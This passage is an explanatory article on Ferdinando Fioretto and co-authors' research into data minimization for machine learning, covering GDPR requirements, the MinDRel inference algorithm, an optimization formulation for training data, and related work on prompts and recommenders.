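# Ferdinando Fioretto on data minimization in machine learning and at inference

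## What is data minimization, and what did Fioretto set out to do about it?

Data minimization is the principle in privacy law that an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Suppose a bank asks a loan applicant for twenty facts, including income, marital status and home address, when three would be enough to make the decision. Under the principle, the bank should not have asked for the other seventeen, which remain in its files, where a thief or a curious employee can find them. Since 2023 Ferdinando Fioretto, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, has worked with several co-authors on what the principle requires when a machine-learning model makes the decision. They study which facts the model needs, whether those facts are the same for every applicant, and how anybody could know this before asking.

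The best-known version of the rule is Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which requires the personal data that an organisation processes to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" given its purposes. What is necessary depends on the purpose, so the rule relies on Article 5(1)(b), the purpose limitation clause. It requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. California's Privacy Rights Act requires that the collection and use of personal information be "reasonably necessary and proportionate", and Brazil's data protection law limits processing to the minimum that its purposes require. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), including Fioretto,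 examined six such laws and found that all of them rest on purpose and relevance. Breaches can lead to fines of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *SoK*, a survey by Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), also including Fioretto.

The GDPR's minimization clause was unchanged in late 2026, though a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus was pending. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital): Presidency note* (2026), from June, lists no change to that clause. It does list a change to the rules on purpose, under which reusing data for scientific research would count as compatible with the original purpose, with no further test. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament will probably not settle its own before February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus*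 (2026).

### Training and inference

A feature is a recorded detail about a person, such as income or age, that a model takes as input. A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse". Training fits the classifier to past records already labelled with the correct class. Inference applies the finished model to a new person. An organisation can collect too much data at either stage, but reducing it means something different in each.

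Staab and colleagues use the example of a hospital to distinguish the two. The hospital gathers laboratory results, demographic details and device readings from its patients, and a cloud company trains a model on this data to predict a disease. Later, the hospital sends a new patient's measurements to the company and gets back a risk score.

In the training stage, the hospital can keep fewer patients or fewer facts about each one, such as an age range instead of an exact age. Deleting one patient's blood pressure rarely matters much, because many other records carry the same pattern. If the hospital removes too much, the model's average accuracy falls. At inference there is only one record, so the hospital can't leave the patient out, and removing the wrong information gives that patient a wrong score. But inference is more promising in one respect, because the patient still has the data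 and keeps whatever the hospital doesn't ask for. Training data is usually trimmed after someone has collected all of it, and Ganesh and colleagues say their framework starts from an existing dataset.

The difficulty at inference is that the organisation has to judge whether a fact matters before seeing it. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, show with a toy loan model that this is sometimes possible. The model has three features, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The bank already knows the applicant's job. Location and income are sensitive, and the applicant can still withhold them. The model computes

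$$1.0 \times \text{Job} - 0.5 \times \text{Location} + 0.5 \times \text{Income}$$

and approves the loan if the total is zero or more. Applicant A has a job score of 1.0. Location and income together can pull the total down by 1.0 at most, so it cannot fall below zero, and the bank can approve A without asking anything. Applicant B has a job score of −0.9, which leaves the total anywhere between −1.9 and 0.1, so the bank has to ask. If B then discloses a location score of 1.0, the total stands at −1.4 and income can add no more than 0.5. The answer is a refusal whatever B earns.

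An applicant with B's job score but a location score of −1.0 would have a total between −0.9 and 0.1, and would have to disclose income too. So even with a model this small, no single short form works for everybody. One applicant has to disclose nothing, another one fact, and a third two, and the bank finds out which case applies only as the answers come in.

### How minimization differs from differential privacy

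Readers who know one technical idea about privacy in machine learning probably know differential privacy, which deals with another danger. It is a property of the procedure that computes a statistic or trains a model. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one person's record. A randomized procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

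$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. Someone who studies the published model therefore learns very little about whether a given person's record was used. Engineers achieve this by adding a measured amount of random noise during the computation.

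The definition doesn't limit what the bank collects. A bank could store all twenty facts about every past customer and still satisfy the inequality by training its model with differential privacy. In the common "central" form, only the server that trains the model adds noise. Staab and colleagues point out that this requires trusting everyone who handles the data before that point.

The next applicant still fills in the whole form. Tran and Fioretto start from this gap. Research on privacy mechanisms has mainly protected the records in the training data, and people who later submit their details to the deployed model may remain exposed. Differential privacy is also hard to extend to them, because it requires that the output barely depend on any one record, and a loan decision has to depend on the applicant's. Applicants could add noise to their own answers before sending them, but the bank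 would then be basing its decision on a distorted income.

Data minimization comes with no inequality of this kind. It reduces the data that goes in, but doesn't guarantee a limit on how much the remaining facts reveal about the missing ones. Fioretto's later work on minimization studied this problem.

### Fioretto's papers on the subject

Fioretto researches privacy, fairness and mathematical optimization. He began working on data minimization with Cuong Tran while at Syracuse University, and later moved to Virginia. The two first raised the question in a January 2023 preprint on privacy auditing at test time (another name for inference). *Data Minimization at Inference Time* appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

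Privacy is only part of the motive for the NeurIPS paper. Organisations also have to verify the information they demand, which takes work, and Tran and Fioretto give auditing financial information as an example. They ask whether a model can reach the same decision without every feature, and report that in some cases people could disclose as little as 10% of their information at the same accuracy. Their algorithm, MinDRel, collects one feature at a time and stops when the decision is settled.

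Tran and Fioretto turned to training data in the May 2024 paper, which they wrote with Prakhar Ganesh of McGill University and the Mila institute and Reza Shokri of the National University of Singapore. Ganesh and colleagues argued that earlier discussion of the principle tended to treat a feature as either needed or not for everyone, when the same fact can be irrelevant to one person's case and decisive in another's. They also objected to the assumption that less data means more privacy. The researchers wrote the legal rule as an optimization problem, solved it approximately on real datasets, and then attacked the resulting datasets. They concluded that the legal requirement does not reliably deliver the privacy people expect of it.

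Some of this depends on an interpretation of legal terms that a lawyer might dispute. Ganesh and colleagues take the "purpose" of collecting data to be training a model that performs as well as possible, and "relevant" data to be whatever contributes to that performance. But a bank's purpose in the ordinary sense is to lend money to people who will repay it. A fact that slightly improves accuracy may be relevant to the model's performance without being necessary for lending. The paper's approach can account for this difference, because the organisation chooses how much loss of performance it will accept.

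The 2025 survey, accepted at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), came from a larger group. Robin Staab and Nikola Jovanović of ETH Zurich are its joint first authors, and the others include Ganesh, Fioretto and Matthew Jagielski of Google DeepMind. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge". The survey addresses the confusion over standard techniques that reduce data but aren't called minimization. Two examples are feature selection, which drops the less useful columns of a table, and federated learning, which trains a shared model while the raw records stay on people's own devices. A company that uses either has little way of telling whether it has met its legal duty by doing so.

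The measure of data minimization changed over these three years. In the 2023 paper it is the share of sensitive features that a person reveals, and in the 2024 optimization problem it is the number of entries left in the table. For Staab and colleagues, minimization is any change to the data that leaves less information for an adversary. They distinguish six adversaries by where each gets access, from the first collection of training records to the finished model. They call counting features a naïve measure of privacy risk because features correlate with one another. This is a fair criticism of the earlier papers' measures, and the 2024 experiments had already provided evidence for it.

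### Whether the principle suits AI at all

Models tend to improve with more data, and some critics doubt that a rule against excess data can work for them. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton, argues at length for loosening the rule. Its funding comes from the firm, more than 85 member companies and other clients. In *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle*, CIPL (2025) proposes keeping the principle but reading it in a "contextual and flexible" way, above all in the early training of large general-purpose models.

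One uncontroversial part of the argument is that necessity depends on what the data is for, not how much of it there is. A very large dataset can be lawful if all of it serves a purpose, and even a single item can be excessive if it serves none. A company that wants to check a hiring model for racial bias may need data on race. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts large training sets, and the authorities in Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein hold that using a lot of data to correct a biased system is consistent with data minimization. But the CNIL refused a pharmaceutical company's request for the records of every active patient at the medical centres in a prostate cancer research project, when most of those patients did not have the disease.

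The main dispute is over data that have no known use yet. CIPL argues that developers often learn which data matter only as they test and refine a model, and that data which look unnecessary today may prove essential later. It wants flexible retention periods and room for socially useful reuse. The UK's Information Commissioner disagrees, holding, in CIPL's summary, that an organisation should not process more data just because they might be useful later. CIPL's own account of the principle is not quite consistent. It says that processing must be essential and not merely useful, but also that an organisation may process additional data where the benefit outweighs the risk to the people concerned. The second test is much looser than the first, and Article 5(1)(c) covers only what is necessary.

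European regulators have meanwhile continued to apply the principle to the largest models. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft tells developers who scrape websites for training data to consider synthetic data first, define precisely what they will collect, and leave out sites that clearly object. After collection, developers could filter again and, where feasible, anonymise the data or replace them with synthetic data. Many of these steps come before any data are collected, which is earlier than where Ganesh and colleagues start.

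A second set of guidelines concerns "legitimate interest", the legal ground that private companies often use for scraping. It lets them process personal data without consent if they need to and if people's rights do not outweigh their interest. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in November, a company must ask whether less intrusive means would reasonably work just as well, taking into account the Article 5(1) principles, which include minimization.

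The Council's October position would add a new Article 88bis to the GDPR, allowing companies to develop and operate AI on this ground. In June the Council's Presidency had declined to pursue a dedicated AI article, partly because it might look like a special regime in a law meant to be technology-neutral. The campaign group noyb is scathing about the article's return and predicts in *AI* (2026) that the commercial interests of AI companies would generally override people's rights. Cornelißen is less critical of the article because the weighing of interests stays in place. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance staff in Irish financial services oppose letting companies use personal data for AI without first getting consent.

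Even so, having a legal ground for using data doesn't permit using more than the purpose requires. Under the draft text in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026), the GDPR's other provisions still apply to anyone relying on legitimate interest. If the final law keeps this, AI developers will still have to show that they need the data they use.

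CIPL proposes a test for showing it. One step is to ask how a smaller dataset would affect the results and whether the gains from more data flatten out. An engineer can measure that for a classifier with a fixed task, such as a bank's loan model, and Fioretto and his co-authors have done so on several datasets. The measurement is much harder to set up for a general-purpose model, because its developers cannot list in advance everything the model is for. A regulator therefore cannot infer how much personal data a language model needs from a finding that most of a bank's customer table is unnecessary for one prediction.

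## How can a model decide when a person reveals only a few features?

In the loan example, the order of the questions matters. The bank could refuse applicant B, whose job score is −0.9, after learning only a location score of 1.0. But if the bank asks for income first and B reports 1.0, the total could still be anywhere between −0.9 and 0.1, so the bank must also ask for location. B has then disclosed two facts when location alone would have been enough. The bank couldn't have foreseen this, because it learns each value only after asking for it.

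MinDRel, the algorithm that Tran and Fioretto propose, therefore has to choose a good next question and recognise when it can stop.

### Knowing when to stop

Divide a person's sensitive features into those revealed so far, $R$, and those still unrevealed, $U$. Let $f_\theta$ be the trained classifier, $x_R$ the revealed values and $X_U$ the unknown ones. Public features, such as B's job, stay fixed at their known values. Tran and Fioretto call $R$ a core feature set if, for some output $\tilde{y}$,

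$$\Pr\big(f_\theta(X_U, X_R = x_R) = \tilde{y}\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The output $\tilde{y}$ is the representative label, which the bank uses as its decision. The failure probability $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the unrevealed features would have changed the model's output. At $\delta = 0$ the core feature set is "pure". Applicant A, with a job score of 1.0, has an empty pure core feature set, and B has one that contains only location. The definition requires agreement with the full model, so if the full model is wrong about B, the decision from the shortened form will usually be wrong too.

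For a linear model, the test for a pure set is simple. Every feature lies between −1 and 1, so an unrevealed feature can move the total by at most the size of its weight. If $s$ is the part of the total that the bank already knows, the final total must lie between

$$s - \lVert\theta_U\rVert_1 \quad\text{and}\quad s + \lVert\theta_U\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert\theta_U\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights of the unrevealed features. If both ends fall on the same side of zero, the bank can stop. The check takes one pass through the features and assumes nothing about how common any value is. It does assume that every applicant stays within the range, so an income beyond the scale's upper end would break the guarantee.

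Researchers who study how to explain a model's decisions use nearly the same idea. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), a paper on linear models that may decline to answer, defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features have. One case can have several such sets, of different sizes. An explanation starts from a complete record, but MinDRel has to choose features before seeing their values, so it can end up with a larger set than necessary, as when B gives income first.

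### Accepting a small chance of error

When $\delta$ is above zero, the bank needs to know how likely the missing values are. MinDRel computes the average of each feature and the covariances between features from the training data, and then treats the features as jointly Gaussian (following a bell curve in several dimensions). Given the revealed values, the unrevealed ones then have mean and covariance

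$$\mu_U + \Sigma_{UR}\Sigma_{RR}^{-1}(x_R - \mu_R), \qquad \Sigma_{UU} - \Sigma_{UR}\Sigma_{RR}^{-1}\Sigma_{RU}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. If people in expensive districts tend to earn more, learning an applicant's location shifts the estimate of income and narrows it. A linear model's total is then also Gaussian, with mean $m_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$. The chance of approval is $\Phi(m_f/\sigma_f)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

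Suppose, for illustration, that location and income are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Before B answers anything, the total has mean −0.9 and standard deviation 0.354, so the chance of approval is $\Phi(-0.9/0.354)$, or about 0.5%. This is below $\delta = 0.01$, so the bank refuses B without asking a question.

| What the bank knows about B | Possible totals | Estimated chance of approval | Entropy (bits) |
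|---|---|---|---|
| Job = −0.9 | −1.9 to 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Job = −0.9, income = 1.0 | −0.9 to 0.1 | 5.5% | 0.31 |
| Job = −0.9, location = 1.0 | −1.9 to −0.9 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Entropy measures uncertainty about the decision. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when approval and refusal are equally likely. Tran and Fioretto prove that a core feature set with a small $\delta$ also has low entropy. Their Proposition 2 states that revealing more features never raises entropy, but the table contains a counterexample, since revealing an income of 1.0 makes the bank less sure of its decision. The proof uses a well-known theorem of information theory that extra information never raises entropy, but the theorem holds for the average over all the answers a person might give, and an individual answer can raise it.

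An applicant with B's job score, an income of 1.0 and a location score of −1.0 would have a total of 0.1, so the full model would approve the loan. At $\delta = 0.01$, the bank refuses this applicant without learning their income or location. Such errors affect people whose hidden features are unusual given their known ones.

### Choosing the next question

If the bank can't stop yet, MinDRel gives each unrevealed feature $X_j$ a score:

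$$F(X_j) \approx -\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} H\big[f_\theta(X_j = z,\; X_{U\setminus\{j\}},\; X_R = x_R)\big].$$

In this formula, $H$ is entropy and $Z$ is a set of plausible values for the feature, drawn from the Gaussian estimate. Tran and Fioretto draw 100 values per feature in their experiments. For each value $z$, the algorithm computes how uncertain the decision would be if the person gave that answer. It averages the results for each feature and asks for the feature with the lowest expected uncertainty. After the person answers, it updates its estimates of the features still missing and runs the stopping test again.

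In B's case, location and income tie because they have equally large weights and the same spread. Asking for either is reasonable, since most answers would settle the decision. Any location score above −0.8 would do so, as would any income score below 0.8.

Under the Gaussian assumption, how much an answer narrows the range of likely totals depends on which feature the person reveals, not on its value. For a linear yes-or-no classifier, exact scores would therefore put the questions in the same order for everyone with the same set of public features. Tran and Fioretto stress that individuals may need to disclose different types of information as well as different amounts, but in this simplest setting they would differ only in how soon the stopping test ends the questions.

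### Neural networks

In a neural network, a feature's influence depends on the values of the others, and the total is no longer Gaussian. MinDRel replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around the most likely values of the missing features:

$$\tilde{f}_\theta \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\tilde{f}_\theta(X_U = \mu_U^{\text{pos}}, X_R = x_R),\; g_U^\top \Sigma_U^{\text{pos}} g_U\big).$$

Here $\tilde{f}_\theta$ is the network's raw score, $g_U$ is the slope of that score with respect to the missing features, and "pos" marks estimates made after the person's answers so far. The approximation is good if the score is nearly linear over the plausible values of the missing features, but poor if it curves sharply.

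The stopping test at $\delta = 0$ also loses its guarantee. MinDRel draws 100,000 combinations of the missing values and stops if the network gives the same output for all of them. If one combination in a million would change the decision, this test would miss it about nine times in ten.

An exact test might have been possible for networks as small as the ones in the paper. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes MinDRel's task as a series of verification problems, each of which involves checking whether any completion of the missing features could change the output. Exact methods for such problems reach their limits at networks with a few thousand ReLU units, a common type, and Tran and Fioretto's network has 20 hidden units. An exact method might still be too slow for an online form.

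### What the experiments found

Tran and Fioretto tested MinDRel on six datasets. Four have two possible outcomes, such as whether a credit card customer will default or whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Of the other two, one divides customers into four groups and the other divides fetal health into three classes. The researchers trained logistic regression (a linear classifier) and the small neural network on 70% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. They chose the sensitive features at random, treated all the others as public, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The main experiments had between two and five sensitive features.

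They compared MinDRel with the ordinary model, which needs every feature, and with a brute-force search for the smallest pure core feature set. The search shows the least that people could disclose at $\delta = 0$, but nobody could use it to protect an applicant because it requires all the sensitive values and tries every subset.

With logistic regression on the two-outcome datasets, people had to reveal at most half of their sensitive features at $\delta = 0$. At $\delta = 0.1$, the share fell to as little as 5%, with a reported accuracy loss of no more than 0.002%. MinDRel's scoring rule required substantially fewer features than asking for them in random order or in order of their weights in the model.

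The loss of accuracy for neural networks is less clear. The main text gives 0.005% as the largest difference for $\delta$ up to 0.1, while the appendix gives the difference from the full model as "at most 2%". The larger figure is safer to rely on. Accuracy also doesn't show how many people would have received a different decision, because a decision that changes from wrong to right cancels one that changes from right to wrong.

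Tran and Fioretto compared the Gaussian shortcut with Bayesian neural networks, which can learn more complicated relationships between features but require a separate network for every subset of missing features. With five sensitive features, training the 32 networks took between 90 and 375 minutes, depending on the dataset, while the Gaussian estimates took about a second. Accuracy and data leakage were about the same for both methods. With more than 15 sensitive features, MinDRel took slightly over a second per person, not counting the time a person needs to answer.

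The headline figure of 10% first appeared in the January 2023 preprint *Personalized Privacy Auditing and Optimization at Test Time*. It is a best case across datasets, and it counts only the sensitive features. The income dataset, for example, has 40 features. If five are sensitive and people reveal 10% of those, the model still uses about 89% of its inputs, because it already had the other 35.

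The experiments choose the sensitive features at random, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the bank dataset, one repetition could treat a customer's age as public and the length of a phone call as sensitive. A real applicant's sensitive features may be the ones that matter most to the decision, in which case the applicant might be able to withhold fewer of them. The experiments also count a feature as withheld even if someone could guess it from the others, and MinDRel itself makes such guesses when it chooses what to ask.

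### How new was the idea?

Ordinary feature selection also reduces the number of inputs, but it removes the same columns for everyone. Staab and colleagues add that it usually aims at accuracy, so any privacy benefit is a by-product, and that it assumes the organisation already holds all the raw data. MinDRel works with a model that has already been trained, and applicants keep the values it does not request.

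Active feature acquisition is more closely related, since it acquires one measurement at a time, for instance when each medical test costs money. Tran and Fioretto distinguish their work from it by saying that earlier studies mostly reduced the number of features needed in training, but this understates what the older research did. Vidal and Ferry trace the approach to cost-sensitive classifiers from 2002, which chose tests one by one to balance their cost against the risk of a mistake, and point out that the same framework applies naturally to loss of privacy. They also note that a decision tree needs only the features on the path it follows. A bank that used a shallow tree would get short, individual questionnaires without any extra algorithm.

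MinDRel adds a way to get such questionnaires from models that normally expect every input, with an exact guarantee in the linear case. Tran and Fioretto also call their paper the first, to their knowledge, on data minimization and accuracy at inference. That claim is too broad. In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) credit 2020 work by Asia Biega and colleagues with tying the need for users' data to a recommender system's performance at inference.

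### From forms to prompts

When a person writes to a chatbot, nobody can list in advance which details the model might use, as they could with a form. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, looked for the least personal information that a prompt can contain and still get an equally good answer. Their method can replace each personal detail with a placeholder, make it vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for "New York"), or keep it.

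The method first tries deleting and blurring each detail on its own, and keeps the detail unchanged if both spoil the answer. Then it starts from the most heavily censored prompt and restores information one step at a time, trying the more private versions first, until the answer passes a quality check. A small language model ranks the versions by privacy. Its rankings matched human judgements in 71% of cases, and in 89% of the cases where the raters largely agreed with each other.

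Zhou and colleagues ran the search with nine models on 533 prompts, some from real conversations and some from medical and legal tests. In the conversations, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details and needed only 5.7% in their original form. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone, could do without only 19.3%. On the test questions, GPT-4.1 could do without 98%, though the researchers had kept only questions that every model answered correctly in all five attempts. They also warn that models may have seen test questions in training, and a model that has memorized an answer needs few of the details.

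The search is more useful for measurement than for protection, because it compares each answer with the one the model gives to the full prompt. To protect people, a system would have to predict the minimum information needed before sending anything. When the researchers asked models to do this, the models mostly kept too much, often making details vaguer when they could have deleted them.

More recent work filters data on the user's own device. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a local program for AI agents that operate websites and apps. Many of these agents send everything on the screen to a remote model, including login codes and private notifications. The program keeps, blurs or removes each element before anything leaves the device. In tests on screens from WebArena, a collection of simulated websites, it substantially reduced irrelevant sensitive content while keeping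 what the agent needed. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that the usefulness of a sensitive detail depends on the task, and its system lets users prioritize either privacy or answer quality.

### Recommendations and the meaning of "necessary"

Recommender systems use a history of what someone has watched, bought or played. Leysen and colleagues asked how much of this history a trained system needs to keep a chosen share of its performance for each user. They tested two recommenders, EASE and the simpler ItemKNN, on film and music data from Netflix, MovieLens and the Million Song Dataset.

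If the system had to keep 98% of its performance, the best method for each dataset retained between 49.3% and 67.3% of the histories with EASE, and between 15.5% and 49.1% with ItemKNN. When the researchers allowed no loss, EASE needed at least 97.8% of the histories, so a third to a half of the data was needed only for the last 2% of performance.

Withholding data affected the loan models much less, and people could withhold at least half of their sensitive features without changing any decision. This is likely because a yes-or-no decision can stay the same even when the inputs change considerably. Applicant A could earn much less and still get the loan, whereas almost any change in the history can shift a ranking of thousands of films.

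The share of entries that users had to keep also varied with the length of their history. On the Netflix data, with EASE and a 99% target, it was 77.8% for people with the shortest histories and 46.0% for those with the longest. It varied considerably even among people with equally long histories, perhaps because some have less predictable tastes. Finding the smaller history took about 61,000 runs of the model per user in the longest group. Like the prompt search, the method starts with data that the company already has.

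Leysen and colleagues conclude that large reductions in data are technically feasible but that a universal standard of necessity would be difficult to implement. How much data is necessary depends on the model, the user, the measure of quality and the loss someone will accept, and they describe some of these technical choices as "arguably arbitrary". The GDPR does not specify whether a 2% loss in recommendation quality is acceptable.

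## What happens when the legal principle is written as an optimization problem?

A bank has to decide how well its model must work before anyone can tell whether its training data is limited to what is necessary. Ganesh and colleagues express that decision as a number. They turn purpose limitation into a performance target and data relevance into a count of retained entries, which should be as small as the target allows. This problem is harder than the one MinDRel solves, because the bank has to train a new model to find out how each removal affects performance.

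### The two-level problem

Suppose the bank has records of $n$ past customers with $p$ features each. The records form a table $X$, and $Y$ holds the known outcomes. The minimization matrix $B$ has one cell for every entry of $X$, containing 1 if the bank keeps the entry and $\perp$ if it removes it. The problem is

$$\min_{B \in \{\perp,1\}^{n\times p}} \lVert B\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\hat\theta; X, Y) - J(\theta^*; X, Y) \le \alpha,$$

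$$\text{where}\quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i \odot B_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\lVert B\rVert_1$ is the number of entries the bank keeps, $\ell$ is the model's error on one customer, and $J$ is its average error. Training on the complete table gives the parameters $\theta^*$. Training on what remains after the removals, written $x_i \odot B_i$ for customer $i$, gives $\hat\theta$. The first line minimizes the number of entries kept, provided that the average error with $\hat\theta$ is at most $\alpha$ higher than with $\theta^*$. The second line is the training that gives $\hat\theta$, a separate optimization problem inside the first.

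The comparison between the two models uses the original, complete records. A model trained on a sparse table therefore still receives every feature of each customer it assesses. The method reduces the data the bank holds for training, but new applicants must still provide the same information.

Many models cannot handle gaps in a record, so the bank may need to impute the missing values. In their experiments, Ganesh and colleagues fill each gap with its expected value given the remaining entries, using the same kind of Gaussian estimate as MinDRel.

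### Columns, rows and cells

The table below shows three ways to remove three of nine entries. Each record lists age, income and location.

| Person | Complete record | One column dropped | One row dropped | Single cells dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 34, $40,000, city | 34, $40,000, – | 34, $40,000, city | –, $40,000, city |
| Ben | 51, $72,000, village | 51, $72,000, – | –, –, – | 51, –, village |
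| Carla | 27, $31,000, suburb | 27, $31,000, – | 27, $31,000, suburb | 27, $31,000, – |

All three versions have $\lVert B\rVert_1 = 6$, so they are equally minimal under the formula if the resulting models perform equally well, even though they differ a great deal for Ben.

Ganesh and colleagues use each as a baseline. Feature selection drops the columns that correlate least with the outcome. Random subsampling drops whole customers, and its individualized version drops cells at random. For feature selection they also work out the cost in a simple case, where the features are independent of one another and jointly Gaussian with the outcome $y$. Dropping a set $S$ of features then raises the lowest achievable mean squared error by

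$$\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y, x^i)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$. A feature with no correlation to the outcome costs nothing to drop. Real features are rarely independent, however, and this ranking would keep two columns that carry the same information if both correlate strongly with the outcome.

### Three ways to approximate the answer

A table with nine cells has 512 possible minimization matrices, and a bank could try them all by training a new model for each. The table in the paper's bank experiment has about 44,600 cells, which gives more than $10^{13{,}000}$ matrices, too many to try. The bank can't judge the cells one at a time either, because the value of each entry depends on which others remain.

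Ganesh and colleagues therefore reverse the problem. Their algorithms fix the number of entries to keep, $k$, and search for the matrix that gives the best model. Repeating this for different values of $k$ shows roughly how small the dataset can get before the loss exceeds $\alpha$.

One algorithm estimates the cost of each removal without retraining. It treats the error as a straight line around the complete table:

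$$J(\hat\theta; X, Y) - J(\theta^*; X, Y) \approx (X - X')^\top L H^{-1} G.$$

$X'$ is the table after the removals, with zeros in the gaps. The product $H^{-1}G$ describes how the trained parameters respond to a change in an entry, and $L$ describes how the error responds to a change in the parameters. The algorithm scores every entry this way and keeps the $k$ entries with the highest scores. Its main weakness is that it uses a linear approximation, which is good only for small changes, to estimate the effect of removing most of the table. The second derivatives in $H$ and $G$ also take a lot of computation for big datasets and complex models.

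Another problem with the derivation is that it gives every entry the same score when the slope $L$ is zero. Training ends at the parameters where the error is lowest, so $L$ is zero there, and the paper's own proof uses this fact one step earlier. The method can rank entries only if $L$ is not quite zero in practice, for instance because training stopped early or included a penalty on large parameters.

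Another algorithm estimates each entry's influence by training many models on copies of the table with random entries removed. It compares the average error of the models that had a given entry with that of the models that lacked it, and keeps the entries whose absence raised the error most. This method assumes that the entries' effects are independent, which is false when features are correlated. If a customer's income and rent carry nearly the same information, removing either one raises the error little, but removing both may raise it a lot.

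Evolutionary search makes no such assumption. It starts with a population of random matrices and alters them by removing ten kept entries and restoring ten removed ones. It also combines pairs of matrices, keeping the cells on which they agree and filling in the others at random. It then trains a model for every candidate matrix and carries the best candidates into the next round. This training makes it the slowest of the three methods, and it has to start again for every value of $k$. Ganesh and colleagues also warn of a higher risk of overfitting, which here would mean choosing a matrix that scored well by luck.

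### How much data the models could do without

The bank data come from a telemarketing campaign and cover 11,162 customers, with 16 features for each. With logistic regression, evolutionary search needed 18.75% of the entries, an average of three per customer, to stay within a 2% drop in accuracy. It needed 6.25%, an average of one per customer, to stay within a 5% drop. In slides for a talk, Ganesh and colleagues summarize the results more cautiously, saying that in many cases they could remove up to 60–70% of the data for a drop of less than 1–2%.

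The researchers minimized only a quarter of the customer records, about 2,790. They set aside another quarter for a privacy test and kept the remaining half complete as "public" data. This public half served as test data and supplied the averages and correlations for filling the gaps in the minimized records. A bank that had minimized all its records would not have had these complete records to draw on.

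The choice of model probably explains part of the result too. Logistic regression with 16 inputs has only 17 parameters, and even at 6.25%, about 2,790 entries remain to estimate them. A model with millions of parameters might need far more entries.

The second main dataset contains 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, which a neural network sorts into ten classes. Here the straight-line method did best, and dropping columns also worked well. The pixels at the outer edge are always empty, so removing them and filling the gaps with zeros gives back the same images. This reduces the number of entries without removing any information. Counting entries has this weakness because $\lVert B\rVert_1$ gives an empty pixel the same weight as a person's income.

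Ganesh and colleagues found similar patterns in census data on income and employment, and in a dataset for classifying wines as red or white. The wine results support the claim that tables often contain redundant entries, but they are not evidence about personal data.

### Five minimized datasets with little in common

Ganesh and colleagues then ran the evolutionary search on the bank data five times, changing only the random choices and keeping a quarter of the entries each time. The five models had similar accuracies, between 75.59% and 76.33%, but no two of the datasets overlapped by more than 25.51%.

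How surprising this is depends on how overlap is defined, and the paper gives no formula. If overlap is the share of one run's retained entries that another run also retained, two random selections of a quarter of the table would overlap by 25% on average. If it is the number of entries both runs retained divided by the number that either retained, the average would be about 14%. The ten values that Ganesh and colleagues report all lie between 24.17% and 25.51%, so close to 25% that the first definition is much more likely. Under that definition, the five runs agreed no more than random selections would have.

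One explanation is that the entries are largely interchangeable, so almost any quarter of the table would work. Another is that the search barely moved from its random starting point, since each mutation changes only 20 of about 44,600 cells. The paper reports that its algorithms outperformed random removal, which suggests that the search found a useful pattern, but the overlap doesn't show what that pattern is.

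The same doubt applies to the claim that individualized minimization "emerges" from the optimization. Ganesh and colleagues base the claim partly on a picture of the minimized bank table in which no feature is consistently favoured, but a random selection would look like that too. The digit images are better evidence, because the search tended to keep the central vertical line of a 1 and the outer curves of a 0.

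These results make it difficult to apply the law's word "necessary" to a single fact, because something is normally necessary if one cannot do without it. If the runs agreed only by chance, about 0.1% of the entries would be in all five datasets, while about 76% would be in at least one. The bank could then show that it needs roughly a quarter of its table, but hardly ever that it needs Ana's income. If Ana objected, the bank could only answer that it needs some customers' incomes and that hers was among those the algorithm kept. A bank that wanted to keep particular entries could also repeat the search until the algorithm kept them, and the result might satisfy the constraint just as well.

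Ganesh and colleagues say nothing more can be removed from these datasets without compromising performance, but their experiment doesn't establish this because they fixed the size in advance. Their result at 18.75% shows that a bank willing to lose 2% of accuracy could remove more. Their more useful conclusion, drawn from the variety of these datasets, is that datasets of the same size may carry different privacy risks.

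### Does the formula match the law?

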